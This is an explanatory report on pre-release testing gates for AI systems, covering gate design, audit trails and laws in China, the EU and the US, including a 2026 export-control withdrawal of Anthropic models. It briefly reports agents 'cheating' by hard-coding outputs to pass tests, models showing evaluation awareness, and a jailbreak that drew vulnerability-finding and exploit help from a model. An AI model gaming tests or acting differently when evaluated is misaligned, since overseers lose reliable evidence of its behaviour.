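# Pre-release testing gates for AI systems: audit trails, regulatory compliance and evidence of effect

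## What a release gate is and how it could reduce harm

A release gate is a checkpoint that a version of an AI system must pass before it reaches users. The developer runs a specified set of tests, compares the results with thresholds set in advance, and records a decision to release the version or hold it back. Software teams have long used similar checkpoints, usually called "quality gates", in their release pipelines. AI systems are harder to check this way because the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and because a small change in wording or settings can alter behaviour on unrelated tasks.

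A release here means any change to what users receive. It could be new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new filter, a new tool or a new system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). A company can change a model's behaviour a great deal by rewriting the prompt, without changing the weights.

### The parts of a gate

Developers use very different triggers for release gates. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing-analytics assistant, still in internal use, that ran tests every time new code was merged into the main branch. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a narrower trigger. It covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses, and this includes every frontier model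 that OpenAI plans to offer outside the company. (That version dates from April 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).) *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, recommends a new review for significant updates, such as adding video to a text-only model. Rewording a prompt in a bank's chatbot would trigger a gate like Maiorano's, but probably not the other two.

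The system then goes through tests. Failing a blocking test stops the release, while other tests only inform the decision. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that answer from retrieved documents, sets each metric to observe, review or block. A few critical failures, such as leaking personal data, block the release whatever the setting. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, so a test that crashes and reports no failures isn't mistaken for one that passed.

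Each blocking test needs a pass mark. Maiorano used five:

- at least 80% of test tasks completed
- context kept in at least 90% of multi-turn research conversations
- a response time under 15 seconds at the 95th percentile
- at least 95% of safety tests passed
- sources cited in at least 80% of the answers that needed them

Maiorano based these marks largely on the system's results in earlier trials. Task success had been about 92–95%, so a mark of 80% left room for ordinary variation. A mark chosen this way can catch a version that is much worse than its predecessor, but it can't show whether the predecessor was good enough.

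OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, apply to dangerous capabilities, so a high score is a cause for concern. Crossing a preset "indicative threshold" doesn't automatically mean OpenAI will find that a model has reached a given capability level, because the company also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Even if it finds that a model has reached the level it calls High, it may still release the model once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

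A decision rule determines what happens to a version given its test results. In Maiorano's gate, a version that met all five marks went forward, and one that fell below 70% of any mark (under 56% for citations, for instance) went back. Engineers reviewed anything in between by hand. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a single pass rate, approving an agent at 95% or above and rejecting it below 80%, and a human at a set level of authority decides the cases in between. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, also sends inconclusive results to a person, along with test suites that cover too little of the agent's behaviour. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes the options more generally: one critical failure can block the release, the criteria can be strictly ranked, or the developer can add up weighted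 scores. Weighting is the most lenient, because a good score on one test can make up for a bad one elsewhere, which may be tolerable when trading speed against helpfulness but is hard to defend when the bad score is for leaking account data.

Someone must be responsible for the release decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone they designate makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

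Most gates can also be relaxed or bypassed. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Engineers could also skip the check. The design in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* puts the gate into the underlying infrastructure so that application code can't bypass it.

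The gate record, the stored evidence of one decision, comes last. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) recommends including the metric values, the thresholds, the decision, pointers to the evidence, the times and the signer's identity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, adds a written justification that includes the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A series of these records, together with later changes, forms an audit trail from which an outsider can reconstruct why a version was released.

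### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs its customer-service assistant on an outside vendor's model. The bank rewrites the system prompt so that the assistant resolves more queries itself instead of passing them to staff. Customers will notice the difference, so the change counts as a release and triggers three blocking tests.

| Blocking test | Pass mark | First run | Retest |
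|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions about fees and accounts | 95% correct | 388 (97.0%) | 386 (96.5%) |
| 300 attempts to extract another customer's data | no leaks | 0 leaks | 0 leaks |
| 200 conversations in which a customer reports fraud | 98% handed to staff | 188 (94.0%), fail | 198 (99.0%) |

In the fraud test, the assistant hands over 188 conversations to a person, short of the 196 needed to pass. Engineers read the twelve failures and find that the assistant, following its new instruction, was offering general advice about passwords. They add a line to the prompt telling it to hand over any conversation that mentions an unrecognised payment. Because this changes the prompt, all three tests are run again. The fraud test uses 200 new conversations from the same pool, because a fix that worked only on the twelve known failures could pass a repeat of the original test. The new version passes,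 and the head of customer operations, the approver named in the bank's policy, signs the release. The gate record contains both test runs, both prompts, the pass marks and the date the bank set them, and the signature.

Suppose the assistant receives 500 fraud reports a week. At the first version's failure rate, 30 of those customers would get password tips and no human help, compared with 5 at the retested rate. So the gate would prevent 25 of these failures a week, if real fraud reports are roughly like those in the test conversations.

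### Benchmarks, monitoring and audits

A benchmark, such as the widely used general-knowledge exam MMLU, measures a model's performance without requiring anyone to act on the score. The bank's 400 questions would work well as a benchmark, and they become part of a gate once a low score stops a release.

Monitoring tracks real use after release. It suits some problems better than any pre-release test, and OpenAI largely puts harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, in this category. Monitoring also matters because test results become outdated. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 scored recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. They estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's current quality had grown as large as the effect of its biggest update. The estimate is imprecise and depends on a few abrupt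 changes, but it gives some idea of how long a decision can rely on one good result.

An audit is harder to distinguish from a gate, partly because people use the word loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that audits can come before or after deployment, so timing alone doesn't separate them from gates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, defines an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) associates the term with episodic inspections that follow a failure or outside pressure. A gate runs before every release and determines whether that version goes ahead, while a periodic auditor reviews accumulated gate records to check whether the gate worked as the developer described.

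*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before deployment can't be enough by itself, because a model that looked acceptable beforehand can still produce catastrophic results if it is used incorrectly.

### What "uniform" means

A uniform standard applies the same tests, test conditions and pass marks to every release in a class. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, rejects a single success target for all systems as "not meaningful" because the remaining risk depends on the domain and on how much the agent does unsupervised. A hospital's triage tool and a bank's chatbot therefore need different pass marks, but two successive versions of the chatbot can share the same ones.

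Uniform testing within a class makes results comparable, and the test conditions matter as much as the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on identical items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the format alone shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. A team that could choose the format could make a failing version pass without improving it.

Uniformity also stops anyone from changing the pass mark late. A product manager with a launch date has an incentive to accept a score of 94% when the pass mark is 98%. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* proposes that developers register exact thresholds in a time-stamped file before they analyse any results. The manager would then have to meet the mark or openly ask for an exception.

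A drawback of fixed tests is that they become outdated, and developers can train models to pass them. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner wanted evaluations to check whether agents were "cheating", for instance by hard-coding outputs that satisfy a test without solving the problem. Another complained that it's difficult to build a benchmark the model hasn't already seen in training.

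Refreshing the tests helps, but it reduces the comparability that made uniform tests attractive. Maiorano expanded the test bank from 59 scenarios to 133 over four weeks, adding cases from internal use and deliberate attacks. Task success drifted down but never fell below 91.5%. Maiorano plausibly attributes the decline to harder tests, though a decline in the system would have looked similar in the combined score. Maiorano also reads the decline as a sign that nobody was writing scenarios for the system to pass. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hard new questions can lower the average even when a system has been tuned to the old ones. One remedy is to keep a fixed core of tests for comparison, add a changing set to catch unexpected failures, and report the two separately.

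### From a gate to less harm

Developers, regulators and customers look to gates for four things: records of why each version went out, compliance with the laws that require testing, releases that behave predictably, and less harm. Records and compliance are the easiest to get. A developer with mediocre tests can still file everything neatly and may satisfy a rule that asks only for testing. Predictability demands more, since the tests have to resemble use and similar versions have to get similar decisions. Less harm depends on a chain of four links, and every one has to hold:

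1. The harmful change goes through the gate, and not around it.
2. The tests detect the problem.
3. The result changes the decision.
4. The fix or the delay lowers harm in use.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose a developer would otherwise ship 100 harmful changes. Of these, 80 go through the gate, and the tests detect 48 (60%). The results change the decision for 36 of the 48, and the fix works for 30 of the 36. The gate has then prevented 30 of the 100 harmful changes, even though each step succeeded at least 60% of the time.

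Evaluators can use change logs, compliance reviews and reports of releases that bypassed the gate to check whether harmful changes reach it at all. Zhang and Esposito found that their interviewing agent's quality changed materially between logged updates. They list unlogged configuration changes and vendors altering a model without changing its name among the possible causes. The invented bank's vendor could likewise change the model overnight, and no one at the bank would know there was a release to test.

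Detection is the link that experiments can study most directly, by comparing test results with later behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives three reasons why ordinary tests may predict that behaviour poorly: they cover too little, their prompts don't represent normal use, and models may show evaluation awareness (recognising a test and perhaps acting differently). Simulating deployment as realistically as possible generally predicted behaviour better. Statistical theory also predicts that even a representative test, if it has few cases, will produce false passes (letting through a version that doesn't meet the standard) and false blocks (stopping one that does).

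Gate records and case reports can show whether gates affect release decisions. Maiorano's gate approved 36 of 38 test runs and rejected 2, both because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. When Maiorano recomputed the decisions without the citation test, all 38 runs passed. So the other four tests never changed an outcome, either because the system was sound in those respects or because the pass marks were too low to catch problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety issues when testing frontier AI systems before release, and that developers then addressed them.

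In Zhang and Esposito's model, an evaluation is worth nothing if repairs can't respond to what it finds, and the firm is worse off by the cost of running it. The firm they studied scored 14 batches of interviews, roughly one every fortnight, but put only three updates that changed the agent's behaviour into production in the same period. It was evaluating a system already in use, but the same reasoning applies to a release gate if nobody has the time or authority to act when a system fails it.

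Evidence on harm in use is the scarcest kind. Maiorano reports that no approved version later triggered a rejection, but the same gate made both judgments, and the system had no outside users to harm. Zhang and Esposito had an outside measure, and found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. They do not claim that the evaluations caused the fall, because they had no unevaluated agent for comparison. Outcome data from industries with older gates can help, and so could studies that compare gated releases with ungated ones. Such studies would also need to count the harm that gates cause, since wrongly blocking a better version can keep a faulty one in service.

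The bank's figure of 25 customers a week depends on the same comparison. The gate spared about seven customers in total if staff reading transcripts would have caught the fault within two days, and 1,300 if nobody would have noticed it for a year.

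## Laws and standards that require testing before release

The bank in the worked example wrote its own testing policy and chose its own pass marks, and it could drop both at any time. Several governments have begun to limit that choice. Their rules differ on which systems need testing, who tests them, what score is good enough and who can read the results. China has a numerical pass mark for chatbots. In Europe and the American states, developers mostly set their own, and the US federal government has a classified threshold. The rules also tend to require testing only in narrow circumstances, and none would clearly oblige the bank to retest its assistant after rewriting a prompt.

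### China's numerical pass mark

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a safety assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This includes general-purpose chatbots.

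The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what that assessment covers. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so falling short of it isn't an offence in itself. Its force comes from the filing process, in which the provider tests its own service and submits the assessment, and provincial and then national officials review it before the service joins the public list of filed services. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard as a reference for their own tests, according to the English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

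The tests cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion of the state to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical or financial information. Passing therefore depends partly on political conformity, which limits how much of the standard other countries could adopt.

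Appendix B gives the test sizes, all of them minimums:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Generated content, checked by keywords or a classifier | same bank | 1,000 | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
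| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The bank for generated content must have at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the others, and the provider must update all the banks at least monthly. A service has to meet every mark, apart from a few optional items elsewhere in the assessment. But the 90% mark applies to all the risks pooled together, so a model could fail every question about trade secrets and still pass. The last two rows set opposing requirements, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

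The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider can't reach it by adding a filter to a bad model. Removing a filter would also leave the score unchanged, even though it would change what users receive.

Providers must repeat the assessment after "important" updates and keep a record each time. The standard doesn't define "important" or set a retention period for the records, and its wording would allow a provider to assess a new version after users have it. Penalties come from the Interim Measures and the laws underlying them, and range from warnings and correction orders to suspension of the service. CSET has doubts about the stricter provisions because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models very quickly.

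### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed testing requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, marks exams or scores people's creditworthiness, and AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. A model that helps a bank decide on loans to individuals would be high-risk, but the bank's customer-service assistant normally would not.

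These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Lawmakers postponed the duties largely because the technical standards meant to detail them weren't ready. Most systems already on the market at those dates will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly.

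Once the Act's rules apply, a provider will have to test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds but must set them in advance. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of most stand-alone systems do this themselves. Some biometric systems need an outside certifier, and AI inside regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment.

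The provider must keep the technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, for ten years. It must keep the automatic logs of the system's operation for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An investigator looking into a complaint a year later could therefore have the test reports but not the logs. National authorities can demand both kinds of record, but the public gets at most a short entry in an EU database. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

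A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applications needs a new assessment if it starts selling the tool to rank current employees for promotion, because the purpose has changed. Letting the tool keep learning from new applications doesn't require one, provided the learning stays within limits that the company documented at the start. Most ordinary maintenance, such as a prompt rewrite or a new version of the underlying model, falls between these two cases. The provider has to judge for itself whether such a change affects compliance, and if it wrongly decides that it doesn't, the modified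 system is released without the required assessment.

### Medical software that changes after approval

American medical device regulation has more developed rules for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves with retraining. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes three parts of the plan: the intended changes, the protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

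A hypothetical example is software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a set of scans held back for testing and raises false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy ones. A version that meets both requirements can go to hospitals without a new submission. That doesn't apply to a version that finds only 91% of the strokes, or to one that has learned to look for tumours, which the plan doesn't cover.

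The manufacturer runs these tests and keeps the records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release. FDA inspectors can read the records, and the public gets a summary of the plan. If the manufacturer releases a change that the plan doesn't cover and that needed a new submission, the device is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". The FDA can then go to court to have the device seized or its sale stopped.

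The FDA's approach comes closer than the other regimes to a full release gate, with agreed tests, fixed pass marks and a decision on each version. But the FDA negotiates each plan separately, so two competing stroke detectors can have different pass marks.

### Reports on the most capable models: Europe, California and New York

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing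 it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

A signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model and its test results, justifies accepting the remaining risk, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes the same element from this requirement. The Commission's AI Office must have the report by launch, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full one within 15 working days. A signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

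The Code lets each company define its own risk tiers instead of setting a common pass mark. The company commits not to proceed if a model's risk falls outside what it has defined as acceptable, and it must normally use independent evaluators as well. It must update its report when it has reason to think the original justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has new tools. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years. The company gives the AI Office the full report and publishes a summary where one is needed to manage the risk.

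The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus has also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and how it uses those assessments to decide whether to deploy a model. When it launches a new or substantially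 modified model, it must publish a report summarising the results of the assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This makes documents like OpenAI's, which used to be only promises, legally enforceable. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they then have fewer commitments to break.

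New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 went much further than California's law. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the final law close to California's. New York still gives developers less time to report a safety incident, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

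### Executive Order 14409

American federal agencies had been testing some models before release under voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after launch but did not provide for public transparency. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

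President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

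Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. Crossing the threshold starts a review, but the order does not specify which findings would lead the government to object to a release, and it does not let the government block one. A separate clause rules out reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service points out that models could escape review if major developers decline to take part or agencies draw the criteria too narrowly.

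### The June 2026 withdrawal

Ten days after the order, the government stopped a release by other means. Anthropic had launched two versions of its newest model on 9 June. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either version. The company couldn't check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched both off for everyone.

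The two sides describe the reasons differently. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had all tested those safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the episode to a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

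Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind didn't need one. The government hasn't published its evaluation, and Anthropic has an interest in playing down the jailbreak, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger.

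Commerce lifted the controls in stages, allowing Mythos 5 to return for approved organisations on 26 June and removing the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

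*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software wasn't an export. An Anthropic customer has challenged the letter in court. Wilful breaches of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than any in the EU's or California's AI laws.

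Nobody can say whether this was a false block, because no one had stated a standard for the models to meet. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter". Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the industry and the government had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have based their dispute on a score.

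The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant for other AI companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Kessler's testimony gives the argument some support. When asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

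### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that unclassified material wasn't necessarily something "we are going to broadcast to everyone". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

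Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The logs would help to investigate a theft but wouldn't show why the government had been satisfied with a model.

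On 9 September more than 25 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that the public can't otherwise hold officials to account and that Congress needs this information to legislate. The government may also be withholding test results. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raises reports that the government had told its main AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

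Another criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch mistakes. This overstates the case a little, because the order gives the work on the benchmark jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. But all three are part of the government, and the NSA's director makes the final decision. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already work with classified material and don't depend on AI companies for money. The review would cost more and take longer, but the benchmark could stay secret.

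Critics also think the secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview. The White House says it is talking to "many more" companies than those three. The effect on competition is also less one-sided than the critics suggest, since the framework reportedly exempts open models and would probably pass over companies with less advanced systems, sparing them a 30-day delay that their larger rivals face. A company whose next closed model might land near the threshold has the most to lose, because it can't tell whether to plan for a review and its biggest competitors had input into the rules.

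The government's security argument for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Foreign intelligence services would learn from a published list of cyber tests which attacks American officials worry about and how well AI can already carry them out. Developers could also use the list to train a model to score just below the threshold. The administration has cited the danger that military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia could misuse the most advanced models. A column in Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could help with cyber attack and defence and which any government would want to keep private. It concedes that secrecy does nothing for public confidence, and notes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety this way.

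These reasons apply mainly to the benchmark. An adversary would probably gain little from knowing which office runs the review, how a company can contest a finding, or what makes an organisation a "trusted partner". The administration hasn't given a specific reason for withholding those details.

### Complying with a standard one cannot read

A company can cooperate with the American framework by submitting its model, answering questions and waiting. But compliance usually means that a company can read a rule, check its own conduct against it and know before acting whether it complies. A company can check itself against the threshold only if officials share enough of it, and the order lets them share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A few large laboratories with security-cleared staff may well get what they need, but a company outside the process can't run the test.

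Even insiders seem unable to predict the release decision. A developer that knew the exact threshold would know whether its model needed a review, but not which findings might lead the Commerce Department to send a letter. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but that didn't protect it three days later.

Developers could comply with tests whose items are classified if the criteria were published. School exams work this way. Candidates don't see the questions beforehand, which makes the exam work better, but they know the syllabus, the pass mark, who will grade them and how to appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could move in this direction under export law by identifying the technical features that concern it, then publishing them as a formal control that applies to every developer. Anthropic has called for a transparent process set out in statute,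 and accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under it.

A secret standard also causes a problem for companies regulated by more than one government. The European Code of Practice requires an unredacted Model Report, except where national security law requires redactions. If American officials classify a model's benchmark result, its developer may have to omit the result from the European report, even though it is one of the more important facts about the model.

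The table compares the regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Trigger | Who tests | Pass mark | Retest after a change | Record kept | Who may see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Filing of a public service that can sway opinion | Provider; officials review | 90% of answers free of 31 risks; refusal marks of 95% and 5% | After "important" updates | Assessment records; no period in the standard | Regulator | Warning up to suspension of service |
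| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Sale or first use | Provider; an outside certifier in some cases | Provider's own, fixed in advance | After a substantial modification | Documentation 10 years; logs at least 6 months | National authorities; short public entry | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, models with systemic risk (under the Code) | Launch | Provider, normally with outside evaluators | Provider's own risk criteria | When the justification may no longer hold; top models generally every 6 months | At least 10 years | AI Office; public summary where needed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction or recall |
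| US, FDA change control plan | Planned change to an authorised device | Manufacturer | Agreed with the FDA for each device | Every change made under the plan | Life of the device, at least 2 years | FDA; public summary of the plan | Seizure or a court order to stop sales |
| California, SB 53 | Launch of a frontier model | Developer | Developer's own framework | New report for a substantially modified model | Unredacted text, 5 years | Public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
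| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Developer | Developer's own framework | Close to California's | Close to California's | Public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Developer opts in and the NSA finds the model covered | Federal agencies | Classified threshold for review; none known for release | Unknown | Access logs, reportedly; period unknown | Government; participants in part | None in the order; export controls in practice |

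## What the audit trail must contain and how it can be checked

A law can make a company keep its test reports for ten years, but the reports are useful only if they contain enough to reconstruct a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended a product that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version answered the customer, which prompt and settings it was using, who approved it and whether anyone had since made an emergency fix. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

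### The fields of a gate record

A gate record should let someone who wasn't there answer all of those questions. It starts with the exact version tested. For the customer-service assistant in the earlier example, this means the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters and the tools, each with its own hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents). A label such as "version 2.3" isn't enough, because an engineer can edit the prompt without changing the label. A bank that rents its model can't hash the weights, because the vendor keeps them. It can store the vendor's version identifier, the date and the vendor's documentation, but it has to trust the vendor that the model behind the identifier hasn't changed.

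If the system looks up answers in a collection of documents, the record must also include the version of that collection. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, studied an advisory chatbot whose operators rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks. The model's weights didn't change, but its rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

The record also needs the test conditions: the test set version, the grader version and the sampling settings. A grader can be a person, a piece of code or a second AI model. If the grader is a model, updating it can change the score of a system that hasn't changed. The sampling settings control how random each answer is.

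The raw outputs take up the most space. In the bank's case they include the full text of all 200 fraud conversations and the score of 198. Without these outputs, nobody can later check whether the grader was right, but companies may be tempted to delete them, especially if they contain personal data.

The pass marks must be dated earlier than the results. The trail should then record the decision, the name of the person who made it, and the reasons. Ojewale and colleagues argue that approvals and waivers belong in the same trail as the technical data, with their rationale and scope, because companies otherwise leave them in informal documents. Dissent belongs there too. If the bank's fraud team had opposed the release and the head of customer operations had overruled them, the record would need to include the objection in the fraud team's own words. The entry for a waiver should give the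 rule, the person who waived it, the reason, and the date the waiver ends.

The field that links a release to later incidents is empty on release day. Since nobody should edit a finished record, staff add each incident as a new entry that points to the version involved and to the decision to release it.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

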